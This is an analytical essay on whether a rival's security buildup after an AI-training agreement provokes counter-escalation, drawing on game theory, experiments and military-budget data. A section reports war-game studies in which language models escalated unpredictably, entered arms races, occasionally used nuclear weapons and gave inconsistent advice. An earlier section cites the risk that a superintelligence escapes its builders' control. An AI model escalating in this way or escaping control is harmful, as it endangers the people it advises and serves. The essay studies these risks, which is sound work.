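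Suppose an observer starts out 10 percent sure that its rival is hostile and responds once it is more than a third sure. If peaceful acts look hostile 5 percent of the time, a hostile-looking act raises its estimate to 69 percent, so it wrongly responds to 5 percent of peaceful acts. If peaceful acts look hostile 20 percent of the time, the estimate rises only to 36 percent, but that is still above a third, so the observer wrongly responds to 20 percent of them. If they look hostile 30 percent of the time, the estimate reaches only 27 percent and the observer does not respond.

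Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that it matters whether a state knows when its rival has misread it. If both sides see every misreading, two peaceful states eventually learn to trust each other. If only the observer knows what it saw, one mistake can start a long conflict, a permanent one, or repeated conflicts with peace in between. The danger may be smaller for patient states, because the players in this repeated game care only about the current round and so aren't restrained by fear of later punishment. Even if an incident channel gave neither side better intelligence, it could help by letting a government learn that its rival had mistaken its new guards for preparations to cheat.

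### How much inspection is too much

More inspection can reduce uncertainty, but Coe and Vaynman warn that too much of it endangers the inspected state. In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other watches for it. In each round, the watching state offers a division of whatever they dispute. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in arms, an investment that succeeds with some probability.

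Inspection must therefore reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the agreement. If the least inspection that deters cheating already reveals too much, no level of inspection is acceptable to both states. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, the states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. They report in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

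A simplified version uses the payoffs from the repeated game, with a δ of 0.8 and no false alarms. A state that cheats for a year gains T − R. If its rival catches it, it loses R − P in every later year. It therefore complies if the yearly chance of detection is at least

(T − R)(1 − δ)/(δ(R − P)),

which is 25 percent with the original payoffs. For the ceiling, let d be the yearly chance of detection, and suppose the inspecting state could turn on its partner and get an average of 1 + 5d a year by using what its inspectors had learned. It prefers the 3 it gets from the agreement as long as d is no more than 40 percent. Inspection that catches cheating between 25 and 40 percent of the time would thus satisfy both states.

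| Buildup | Floor | Ceiling | Is there an acceptable level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 40% | Yes |
| Defences that make cheating less rewarding (T = 4) | 12.5% | 40% | Yes, with more room |
| Preparation for breakout (T = 7) | 50% | 40% | No |
| A cyber force that doubles what the inspecting state gains from secrets | 25% | 20% | No |
| Defences that halve what it gains from secrets | 25% | 80% | Yes, with more room |

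The fourth row describes a buildup by the inspecting state, which may not intend to cheat. Its new cyber force still makes inspection more dangerous for its partner, because the force could use what the inspectors learn about the partner's networks. The partner might respond by restricting the inspectors, and the first state could easily take that as a sign of cheating.

In Coe and Vaynman's full model, preparation for breakout narrows the range from both ends. It raises the floor because secret arming is more likely to succeed before anyone catches it. It lowers the ceiling because the inspected state could gain by shutting out the inspectors and arming openly. To prevent this, the inspecting state has to offer it more, so the inspecting state keeps less for itself and has less reason not to attack.

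Iraq after the Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. The United States was helping Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The Iraqi office that hid the weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could hardly examine one without learning about the other. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, and senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons.

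A buildup can also make a state more willing to admit inspectors. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspection partly because it would reveal how dangerously low some stocks of war material had fallen. Refilling those stocks would have weakened this objection.

### Whether talk can stop fear from spreading

States in a prisoner's dilemma want to cheat even when they trust each other. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) instead considers a stag hunt, in which almost all states prefer mutual restraint but would arm if they expected their rival to. A few aggressive states can be enough to start an arms race.

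In the model, two states decide at the same time whether to arm. Each knows its own cost of arming, which may be political as well as financial, but not the other's. Suppose this cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, arming alone brings a gain of 0.5, and being unarmed against an armed rival brings a loss of 10. About 6 percent of states have a cost below 0.5 and arm whatever their rival does. States with slightly higher costs know this and arm as a precaution, which raises the share to 14 percent. That leads more states to arm, and the share rises to 22, 33, 45, 60, 78 and 98 percent, until every state arms.

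Baliga and Sjöström give the exact condition for this to happen. For every possible cost of arming, the share of states whose cost is no higher, multiplied by the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival, must be at least as large as that cost. The fear stops spreading if aggressive and nearly aggressive states are rare enough.

Protective security could also prevent counter-escalation by making states less vulnerable to each other's weapons, even if nobody's intentions become any clearer. Suppose better defences on both sides reduce the loss a state suffers by being unarmed from 10 to 6. With the other numbers unchanged, only 20 percent of states arm. Baliga and Sjöström assume that this loss always exceeds the cost of arming, so the example goes beyond their theorem.

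Baliga and Sjöström also ask whether the two states could avoid an arms race by talking first. They find an equilibrium in which the most aggressive and the most peaceful states send a friendly message, and those in between send a tough one, even though a friendly message carries no penalty and every state wants its rival to stay unarmed. If both messages are tough, neither state arms. If one is tough and the other friendly, both arm. If both are friendly, peaceful states stay unarmed and aggressive ones arm.

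The states in between accept more arms races in exchange for knowing what their rival will do. Their tough message also separates them from the states that send friendly ones, which stops the fear from spreading. A peaceful state can then trust a friendly message, provided the most aggressive states are rare.

With the original numbers, talk can raise the chance that neither state arms from zero to about 41 percent. If the gain from arming alone were 0.01 instead of 0.5, only about one state in 800 would arm regardless, and the chance would be about 85 percent. So a buildup that made a surprise advantage more valuable would make diplomacy less effective. Talk also can't expose the most aggressive states, since they benefit from sounding peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk doesn't help at all in a prisoner's dilemma, where each state is known to want to arm whatever the other does.

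### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

It therefore matters whether AI rivals are playing a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to artificial superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start by assuming, as advocates of racing do, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

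They argue that racing is extremely dangerous on those assumptions. A nuclear-armed rival might attack before the project was finished. The winner might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army. Even if the winner kept control, the system would give a few people enormous power over their own country. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected its rival to race.

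Their numerical example doesn't quite match the argument. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, the printed table makes restraint the best choice even against a rival that races, so trust wouldn't matter. Reversing the two middle pairs creates a trust dilemma. A state then gets 10 from mutual restraint, 2 from racing alone, 1 from mutual racing, and 0 from restraint while its rival races. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 percent likely to hold back too.

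Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. But the required confidence that a rival will cooperate is only 11 percent because their table makes being left behind only slightly worse than racing. Elsewhere they write that states regard being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If being left behind is worth −50 instead of 0, a state needs to be 86 percent confident that its rival will cooperate. A buildup that improved the state's chances of surviving a rival's breakout, and so raised the value of being left behind to −10, would lower the figure to 58 percent. A buildup that made racing alone worth 8 instead of 2 would raise it from 86 to 96 percent.

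If racing alone were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence would be enough. If a successful race were worth 20 and a failed one nothing, a state would prefer mutual restraint only if it thought its chance of avoiding all three dangers was below one half. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers are grave enough, but an optimistic government might disagree. In their own example, the United States goes ahead when it is 90 percent sure it could control superintelligence and sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise.

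Repetition would also protect an agreement much less if cheating could bring a decisive advantage. Suppose a state that cheats in the repeated game has some chance of making its advantage permanent, so that it gets T every year and its rival can never punish it. With the original payoffs and a δ of 0.8, the agreement fails once that chance exceeds 37.5 percent. After a buildup that raises T to 7, the threshold falls to about 17 percent. An agreement on superintelligence would then have to depend on both states fearing the technology, or on inspectors catching a violation early.

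Katzke and Futerman's discussion of inspection draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which argues that arms control works best when observers can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology isn't closely integrated with the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects meet both conditions because they would need enormous, visible data centres. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

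They are also optimistic about enforcement, and suggest that rational states would have no reason to defect if they recognised each other as rational. Baliga and Sjöström's model gives reason to doubt this, because its states are also rational, but a few aggressive ones can still make all of them arm.

In Katzke and Futerman's account of a race, protective security is a particular problem because rivals that can't keep up by stealing a project's work may decide to attack instead. The same reasoning could apply under an agreement if a state suspected that its rival was hiding a project behind its new defences.

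### Where the models agree and differ

In all of these models, both sides need a reason to show restraint. Extra patience on one side can't make up for a partner that gains by cheating, and in Baliga and Sjöström's game where the states can't talk, neither stays unarmed unless it thinks the other might. Most of the models also imply that raising the reward for acting alone makes restraint harder. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game where one side moves first, however, the reward for striking first doesn't affect how much mistrust the first mover can tolerate, because its rival sees and answers every hostile act.

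The effect of a defensive buildup depends on the model. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threshold for cooperation doesn't depend on how much a state loses when its rival cheats, so a buildup that only reduces that loss doesn't affect whether the agreement survives. In the stag hunt and the trust dilemma, fear of that loss is a reason to arm, so such a buildup can keep the peace.

The models also differ on whether better information helps. More accurate inspection always helps in the simple repeated game, but it can be dangerous in Coe and Vaynman's model. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a moderately reliable signal can be worse than a poor one.

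The biggest difference between the models is in what the states want. In a prisoner's dilemma a government would cheat if it could get away with it, while in a stag hunt it would cheat only if it feared the other side would. The modeller chooses between these games by setting the payoffs, so solving the model can't show which one describes Washington or Beijing.

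## What experiments and war games show about reading a rival's arms

Experimenters can show people a rival's arms and ask how they interpret them, or pay people to play a game in which they must guess a rival's motives. Participants may reason less well than the states in a formal model, and their mistakes are often the most useful part of the result. Few of these experiments study a buildup that follows an agreement, so applying them to an AI agreement requires some extrapolation.

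### Surveys in the United States and China

In security-dilemma thinking, people see their own country's arms as obviously defensive and the other country's as a threat. In a survey experiment reported in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found this thinking among the American and Chinese publics, and it was especially pronounced among the Chinese respondents.

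They also tested a popular remedy, imagining the situation as the other side sees it. This significantly changed the policies people preferred, but often toward escalation, and the effect depended on what people already believed. That is plausible, since someone who thinks a rival is planning an attack will probably imagine that planning when asked to take the rival's point of view. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns of risks in relying on empathy to correct misperceptions.

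*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which reanalyses surveys and experiments from the two countries, reports that perspective-taking reduces support for escalation. This preprint has not been peer reviewed, so the 2024 experiment deserves more weight, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the backfire as settled.

For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that might soften the security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive arms, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the prompts readily made the other country seem less threatening.

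The result for offensive and defensive arms is discouraging for a government that hopes to calm its rival by explaining that its new spending is defensive. But prompting respondents to think about the distinction is a weak treatment. They weren't told that the rival had bought defensive equipment instead of missiles, and people might care a good deal about that.

*The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in the United States and China in which a sense of their state's power led people to perceive greater threats. The proposed explanation is that feeling powerful makes people rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs. If governments react the same way, a state that has just finished its own buildup may be more alarmed by its rival's, even though it has less to fear.

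### Who believes a reassuring act

In the survey experiment behind *Quick on the Draw*, Americans treated the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not treat the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. This suggests that a state that signs an agreement and later builds up may get less credit for signing than it expects.

This asymmetry could determine whether an observer responds to a buildup. Suppose a rival's signing should lower an observer's estimate that the rival is expansionist from 30 to 10 percent. If the rival then builds up when everyone expects restraint, the estimate rises to 33 percent, using the earlier probabilities of a buildup (0.9 for an expansionist state and 0.2 for a security-seeking one). An observer who gives little credit for signing might lower the estimate only to 25 percent, and the same buildup would raise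 it to 60 percent. If observers respond only when the estimate exceeds 50 percent, only the second would respond.

People also differ in how much credit they give to costly signals. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people most likely to change their minds in response to costly signals were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals pushed opinions further apart. The researchers favour motivated scepticism as the explanation, meaning that people tend to accept information that fits their beliefs and find fault with information that doesn't.

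A hypothetical example shows how this differs from ordinary updating. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival is expansionist, and another thinks there is a 60 percent chance. The rival then does something that a security-seeking state is five times as likely to do as an expansionist one. If both people fully update on this evidence, their estimates fall to 5 and 23 percent, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 18. If only the first person updates, the second stays at 60 percent and the gap grows to 55 points.

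The Iran experiments were about reassurance, but the same scepticism could affect how people read a buildup. An agreement might then survive a rival's buildup under a dovish government but collapse under a hawkish successor, even if the rival's behaviour hadn't changed.

### A game with hidden motives

Survey respondents lose nothing if they misjudge a rival, but Yoder and Haynes paid laboratory participants according to how well they did in a game based on Kydd's model of reassurance. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), they report 8,046 observations from 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates at Purdue University, over 18 sessions.

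In each game, the experimenters paired two players at random and gave each a secret type. Security-seeking players had the incentives of a stag hunt, and expansionist players had those of a prisoner's dilemma. Players knew their own type but were told only the chance that the other was security-seeking, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The game then had five steps:

1. Both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.
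2. Each saw what the other had done and what it had earned.
3. Each guessed the other's type, winning 50 cents for a correct guess, and gave a confidence level between 50 and 100 percent.
4. Both chose again whether to cooperate or defect.
5. Each saw its final payoff.

The second round always had the same payoffs.

| Player's type and choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
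| Security-seeking, cooperates | $1.00 | $0 |
| Security-seeking, defects | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| Expansionist, cooperates | $0.67 | $0 |
| Expansionist, defects | $1.00 | $0.33 |

In this round, a security-seeking player earns more by cooperating only if the other player is more than 50 percent likely to cooperate, while an expansionist player always earns more by defecting. It is therefore important that a player can use the first round to earn the other's trust.

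Yoder and Haynes varied the first-round payoffs from a fifth of the second-round payoffs to twice as much. Suppose the two rounds are worth the same and a third of players are security-seeking. If security-seeking players cooperate in the first round and expansionist ones defect, cooperating costs a security-seeking player 11 cents on average and an expansionist one 33 cents. Either type can expect to gain 22 cents in the second round by winning the other player's trust. Only a security-seeking player therefore benefits from cooperating, so cooperation reliably signals that a player is security-seeking.

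If the first round is worth less than two thirds of the second, cooperating costs an expansionist player less than 22 cents, so pretending to be peaceful is worthwhile. If the first round is worth twice as much as the second, cooperating costs a security-seeking player the whole 22 cents, so it has no reason to take the risk. Kydd claims that some useful middle range always exists, however low trust is at the start.

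The players behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. Security-seeking players made up less than 60 percent of those who cooperated when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 percent when it was worth twice as much. Players also became more trusting after seeing cooperation at higher stakes. Pairs of security-seeking players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range.

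But security-seeking pairs cooperated far less than Kydd's model predicts. Under the model, they always cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust that the experiment used. When Yoder and Haynes pooled the three levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate at any level of stakes was just over 40 percent. Even when two thirds of players were security-seeking, the rate peaked at 54 percent. When only a third were, 60 to 80 percent of security-seeking pairs failed to cooperate at the middle stakes, so initial distrust mattered more than Kydd expected.

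These rates overstate how suspicious individual players were, because mutual cooperation requires both players to cooperate. If each player cooperates 65 percent of the time, independently of the other, both cooperate only 42 percent of the time. Still, security-seeking players defected in 43 percent of the first rounds in which they should have cooperated. In one such condition, cooperating was worth an average of 91 cents and defecting 65 cents.

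Some of these players may have disliked risk, but Yoder and Haynes think many were irrationally pessimistic. After seeing the other player cooperate, players who had defected raised their estimate of the chance that the other was security-seeking by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated. The defectors also guessed the other player's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators. But players stated these beliefs after making their first move, so some defectors may have been justifying that move.

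Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a trait of some people rather than a rational response to a dangerous world. A rival government could include both people who have this trait and people who don't. Their results also suggest that a low-stakes agreement, such as an incident channel, would barely change how states see each other, because an expansionist state would lose almost nothing by joining. A strict cap on training might change their views more, but frightened governments are less likely to sign one.

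The game leaves out the ambiguity of a security buildup. Players could see whether the other player had cooperated, and only the motive was hidden. Under an AI agreement, a government would first have to decide whether its rival's new cyber budget counted as cooperation.

The players also had no public to answer to. Quek has run a laboratory experiment on whether leaders can reassure a rival by committing themselves in front of such a public. In another experiment, conducted during the US–China trade war and listed on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, he identified ways of presenting de-escalation as a win that reduced public disapproval of the Chinese government. The United States could undermine this effort by also presenting events as a win, even if it was the side backing down.

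Something similar could happen under an AI agreement. A government may see no hostility in its rival's new data-centre security and prefer not to respond, but find that harder once the rival's leaders boast about it at home.

### From students and voters to governments

Experiments on students and survey respondents are better evidence about leaders than they seem, even though the participants don't run governments. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer analysed 162 paired treatments, in which researchers had run the same experiment on political elites and on the public. He found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions, and that many of the differences in their attitudes come from the elites' backgrounds and other characteristics rather than any special expertise.

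Experience may not make leaders judge signals more alike either. The Israeli legislators in Yarhi-Milo and colleagues' experiment varied considerably in how credible they found costly signals. Their foreign policy dispositions explained this variation, rather than their military and political experience. This fits the Iran experiments, where a signal's effect depended on who received it.

A more serious difference is that governments decide in groups. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Kertzer et al., 2025) compared how groups and individuals judge an adversary's resolve. Groups started with higher estimates and changed them less in response to new information. If groups judge motives in the same way, a cabinet that distrusted its rival before signing an agreement would be slow to revise its view afterwards. A buildup might not change that view much, but the cabinet would also be hard to reassure.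 Three other group experiments, in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that make people more hawkish, whether or not the groups had a leader.

How long governments have to decide may also affect how they respond. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combine an experiment on time pressure with a survey of thinking styles, a text analysis of American foreign policy elites during the Cold War, and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They argue that people lean towards retaliation and the deterrence model when they rely on intuition, and towards diplomacy when they think carefully. If so, an agreement that gives governments months to examine a suspicious buildup should produce less counter-escalation than one that gives them days, even if the extra time brings no new facts.

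Officials' private views can also differ from what they are willing to recommend. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 people from the American foreign policy community and ran a survey experiment on nearly 500 professionals. Participants' views on China varied noticeably, but many perceived groupthink or what they called "hawkflation". An experiment that records only private opinions could therefore underestimate how strongly a government would respond to a Chinese buildup.

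Experiments can also exaggerate effects. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues replicated and extended a range of survey experiments, varying how much background respondents received. They found no evidence that using hypothetical situations substantively changed the results, but adding context weakened the treatments' effects. Officials have much more context than a survey respondent who reads a few sentences, so a single fact about a rival's budget would probably affect them less.

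The difference in stakes is harder to correct for. A player who misjudged a partner in Yoder and Haynes's game lost about a dollar, while a leader who underestimates a rival could lose a war. That risk might make leaders weigh the evidence more carefully or assume the worst more quickly, and the laboratory results can't show which is more likely.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also had AI language models play the role of governments. The results don't show how a human leader would react, so they matter to counter-escalation mainly because officials may ask a model to interpret a rival's buildup or suggest responses.

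*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings on how AI models behave in war games. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most of the models they tested in war games among invented countries escalated suddenly and unpredictably. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China war game that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

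Newer models still escalate in simulated crises. In a King's College London study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. When both sides were highly credible, the conflict sped up. Models under acute pressure sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose accommodation or withdrawal.

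The finding about credibility fits poorly with the deterrence model, which predicts that a credible threat will restrain a rival. But the models in Payne's simulation were already in a nuclear crisis and received open threats, whereas a state that guards its data centres after signing an agreement threatens nobody. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about whether the models would have read peacetime security spending as hostile.

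Press coverage made the results sound more dramatic. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, cites the King's College study as finding that models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time. Payne's abstract for the study describes strategic nuclear attack as rare. Both can be true only if the 95 percent includes lesser steps, such as nuclear threats or smaller strikes.

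The commentator objects that the scenario is unrealistic because no political leader would hand such a decision to a machine or follow its advice against his own judgment, and because there is no record of nuclear wars on which to train one. He sees more danger in people making bad decisions during an AI arms race, partly because estimating a rival's AI capabilities is much harder than counting its ships. His objection is a fair criticism of treating the simulations as forecasts, but it is less persuasive about routine analysis, where a model might summarise a rival's budget long before any leader saw it.

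Jensen and colleagues tested models as advisers. They wrote 151 scenarios with no correct answer, including 76 on nuclear escalation and 25 on whether to cooperate with an agreement limiting nuclear weapons or their spread. They produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that framed the problem. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

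In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Of the eight models, Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 percent, but also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, at 1.9 percent. These models appear less prone to escalate than Payne's. This doesn't show that models have become more cautious, because Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time, while Payne's models had to respond to each other over many turns.

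The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea in an otherwise identical situation. Three of the models were more likely to choose a nuclear option when the scenario included statements that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible. A ministry that described a rival's buildup to its model in alarming terms might therefore get a more alarming assessment.

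All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Full agreement is a demanding test, since a model that gives its usual answer 85 percent of the time will give it five times in a row only 44 percent of the time. But if the models were that consistent on every prompt, at least four answers would agree on about 84 percent of them, and the actual figure was 67 percent. On some prompts, the models' answers must have been much closer to random. An official who asked once and got a firm answer could not tell whether the question was one of these.

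The models differed less on arms control than on escalation. Jensen and colleagues compared every pair of models and found significant differences in 10 of 28 pairs in the arms control scenarios and 27 in the escalation scenarios. But in the arms control scenarios, the models chose only whether to cooperate. Every version of these scenarios also included a local official's opinion, so the effect of that opinion is unknown. Researchers could better test AI agreements by telling a model that its country had signed one and then describing the rival's new spending.

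### A direct test

The same sequence would make a good experiment on people. A starting point is *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* (2023), in which Casler and Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans whether the United States should ratify a hypothetical agreement. They varied the agreement's subject (climate change or nuclear proliferation) and the foreign leader whose view respondents considered (China's or India's). Researchers could extend the scenario past ratification to study what happens when one party builds up.

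American and Chinese respondents could read about a rival that increases its security spending by a fixed amount. The researchers would vary three things.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Agreement | None; a cap on training runs that doesn't mention security spending; the same cap with a clause that allows it |
| Rival's spending | No increase; offensive cyber tools; software repair and network defence; guards and locks at data centres |
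| Advance notice | The rival announces the increase six months ahead; the rival gives no notice |

Notice applies only when there is an increase, so the design has 21 combinations. In every version, the respondent's own intelligence service would confirm what the rival had bought. Otherwise respondents might treat an unannounced increase as a rumour, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of notice from the effect of doubt about the increase.

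Respondents would first estimate the chance that the rival is expansionist. They would then choose whether to do nothing, ask for an explanation or make a similar purchase. Those with an agreement could also suspend or leave it. Asking about motives and responses separately would show whether people who see no hostility still want to match the spending, perhaps as insurance.

If an agreement creates an expectation of restraint, unannounced spending should alarm respondents more under the cap that doesn't mention it than under no agreement. The clause that allows the spending should remove most of this extra alarm. If respondents react the same way to guards and offensive cyber tools, the problem is how they interpret arms, since the experiment would have told them exactly what the rival bought. The experiment needs the versions with no spending increase to test whether people give a rival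 credit for restraint.

The experiment would have to be large. With 250 people in each combination, or 5,250 in each country, researchers who pooled the three kinds of spending would have nearly an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the effect of notice under the silent cap and its effect under no agreement. For a single kind of spending under a single agreement, they could reliably detect only effects of notice of about 13 points or more.

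A laboratory version could add real costs to Yoder and Haynes's game by letting each player buy protection after the first round. The protection would raise a player's payoff for cooperating with a defector from nothing to 20 cents. A security-seeking player who bought it would then need to be only 29 percent sure, instead of 50 percent, that the other player would cooperate before cooperating in the second round. Rational players should therefore be more willing to cooperate with a security-seeking partner who has bought protection. The experiment would show whether real players are, or whether they take the purchase as a sign that the buyer is about to defect.

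In some sessions, the same purchase could also raise the reward for exploiting the other player by 40 cents. A security-seeking buyer would then earn $1.07 by defecting against a cooperator and $1.00 by cooperating, so a purchase made for protection would give the buyer a reason to cheat. Experimenters could test the effect of advance notice with money at stake by telling some players beforehand that everyone may buy protection and letting others find out when a partner buys it.

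Former officials could play a longer version as a war game, in teams that negotiate a cap on training and then receive reports of each other's spending. Few teams could take part, so the game would be better for observing how suspicion develops than for measuring how often it does. Giving some teams an hour to answer each report and others a full day would test whether more time to think reduces retaliation. The organisers could also collect each player's private estimate of the rival's motives before the discussion and compare it with the team's decision.

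## What spending data show about rivals' reactions

Military budgets, unlike war games, involve real money, and most governments publish at least the yearly total. Researchers have therefore searched these budgets for signs that rivals react to each other. Most start from two equations by Lewis Fry Richardson, the physicist whose work Jervis drew on for the spiral model.

### Richardson's equations

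Richardson assumed that three things change a state's level of arms. It rises in reaction to the rival's arms. It falls under the burden of the arms the state already has, which Richardson called fatigue. It also rises because of a standing grievance, which would make the state arm even if its rival had nothing. If x and y are the two states' arms, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

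The left side of the top equation is the rate at which the first state's arms change, and k, a and g are that state's reaction, fatigue and grievance. The letters l, b and h are the same terms for its rival.

Suppose both states have a reaction of 0.4, a fatigue of 0.6 and a grievance of 2. Both then settle at 10 units of arms, where the rival's arms add 4 units a year, the grievance adds 2 and fatigue removes 6.

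Now one state's grievance rises to 3, perhaps because it fears a third country. It settles at 13 and its rival at 12. If the rival had stayed at 10, the first state would have stopped at 11.7, so almost half of its increase comes from the two states reacting to each other. The rival has no new grievance, so its whole increase of 2 is counter-escalation.

This response is slow. After one year the first state has 10.8 units and its rival 10.1, and after five years they have 12.1 and 11.1. A researcher comparing budgets a year apart could easily miss a reaction that would eventually raise the rival's arms by a fifth.

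If reaction is stronger than fatigue in both states, their arms levels never settle. With a reaction of 0.7 and a fatigue of 0.6, each state adds 3 units a year when both have 10 and 4 units a year when both have 20. Richardson suggested that such growth could lead to war, but Smith (2020) says in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead.

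When the states differ, their spending settles if the product of their fatigue coefficients (a × b) is greater than the product of their reaction coefficients (k × l). For example, if both have a fatigue of 0.6, spending still settles when one reacts at 0.9 and the other at 0.2. One calm state can therefore stop an arms race in Richardson's equations, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a patient state couldn't save an agreement with a partner that gained by cheating.

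Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable, so adding a third rival can start an arms race. With the original numbers, any two states would settle at an arms level of 10. But if there are three and each reacts to both of the others, each state's total reaction is 0.8, which exceeds its fatigue of 0.6, so their arms grow without limit.

### What an agreement would have to change

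An agreement could lower the level of arms by weakening reactions, increasing fatigue or reducing grievances. The table shows three changes that would each halve the level in the example. The last two columns show what happens if one state's grievance later rises by 1.

| Effect of the agreement | Level at which both settle | Later rise in the builder's arms | Later rise in its rival's arms |
|---|---|---|---|
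| None | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Reaction falls from 0.4 to 0.2 | 5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Fatigue rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Grievance falls from 2 to 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Settling a quarrel lowers both sides' arms, but a later buildup still provokes as large a response as before. To reduce counter-escalation itself, an agreement has to change how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, or how much the burden of its own spending restrains it (fatigue). Advance notice of new spending might weaken the rival's reaction. Fatigue is harder for a treaty to influence, since it depends mostly on taxpayers and finance ministries. A cap on AI training doesn't directly change the quarrel, the reaction or fatigue, and if it leads each side to expect restraint, it could even strengthen the reaction to a buildup that the cap allows.

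### India and Pakistan

Richardson tested his equations on the spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth he found as support. But two states that each raised spending by 5 percent a year for purely domestic reasons would produce the same pattern. Later researchers have therefore tried to determine whether a state's budget responds to its rival's after accounting for other influences.

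India and Pakistan provide some of the best evidence. According to Smith, their budgets between 1962 and 1997 looked more like a stable process of action and reaction than those of other rivals, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both countries became nuclear powers. This fits Jervis's argument that nuclear powers need not match each other's arms, though Pakistan may have been unable to keep up. Figures in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?* (Sheikh and Aslam, 2015) show that India's average spending, adjusted for inflation, was 52 percent higher in 2001–10 than in the previous decade, while Pakistan's was 13 percent lower.

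Even for the earlier years, researchers disagree about who reacted to whom. According to Sheikh and Aslam's review, Deger and Sen's study of 1960–85 found that Pakistan responded to India's spending but India didn't respond to Pakistan's. Yildirim and Öcal, who studied 1949–2003, found influence in both directions. Oren's study of 1947–90 found that each country spent more when the other behaved more aggressively, but less when the other spent more. If Oren is right, the rival's conduct alarmed the two governments more than its budget did, and a state that wanted to avoid counter-escalation would need to be at least as careful about the threats it makes as about what it buys.

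Sheikh and Aslam made their own estimates for 1972–2010 using the generalised method of moments, a statistical technique that can handle two variables that influence each other. They estimated that when India's spending rose by a dollar, Pakistan's rose by 45 cents, and when Pakistan's rose by a dollar, India's rose by $2.21. They conclude that the two countries are in an arms race.

However, Sheikh and Aslam's two equations describe a single relationship between the budgets. The figure of 2.21 is 1 divided by 0.4524, the unrounded Pakistani estimate, and every other term in the Indian equation also follows from rearranging the Pakistani one. The equations therefore can't show whether India was reacting to Pakistan, Pakistan to India, or both to something else. Ordinary regression on the same data gave a negative relationship, though Sheikh and Aslam consider that method unreliable here.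 When they used only the previous year's budgets to predict changes, neither country's spending had a statistically significant effect on the other's.

### Greece, Turkey and the superpowers

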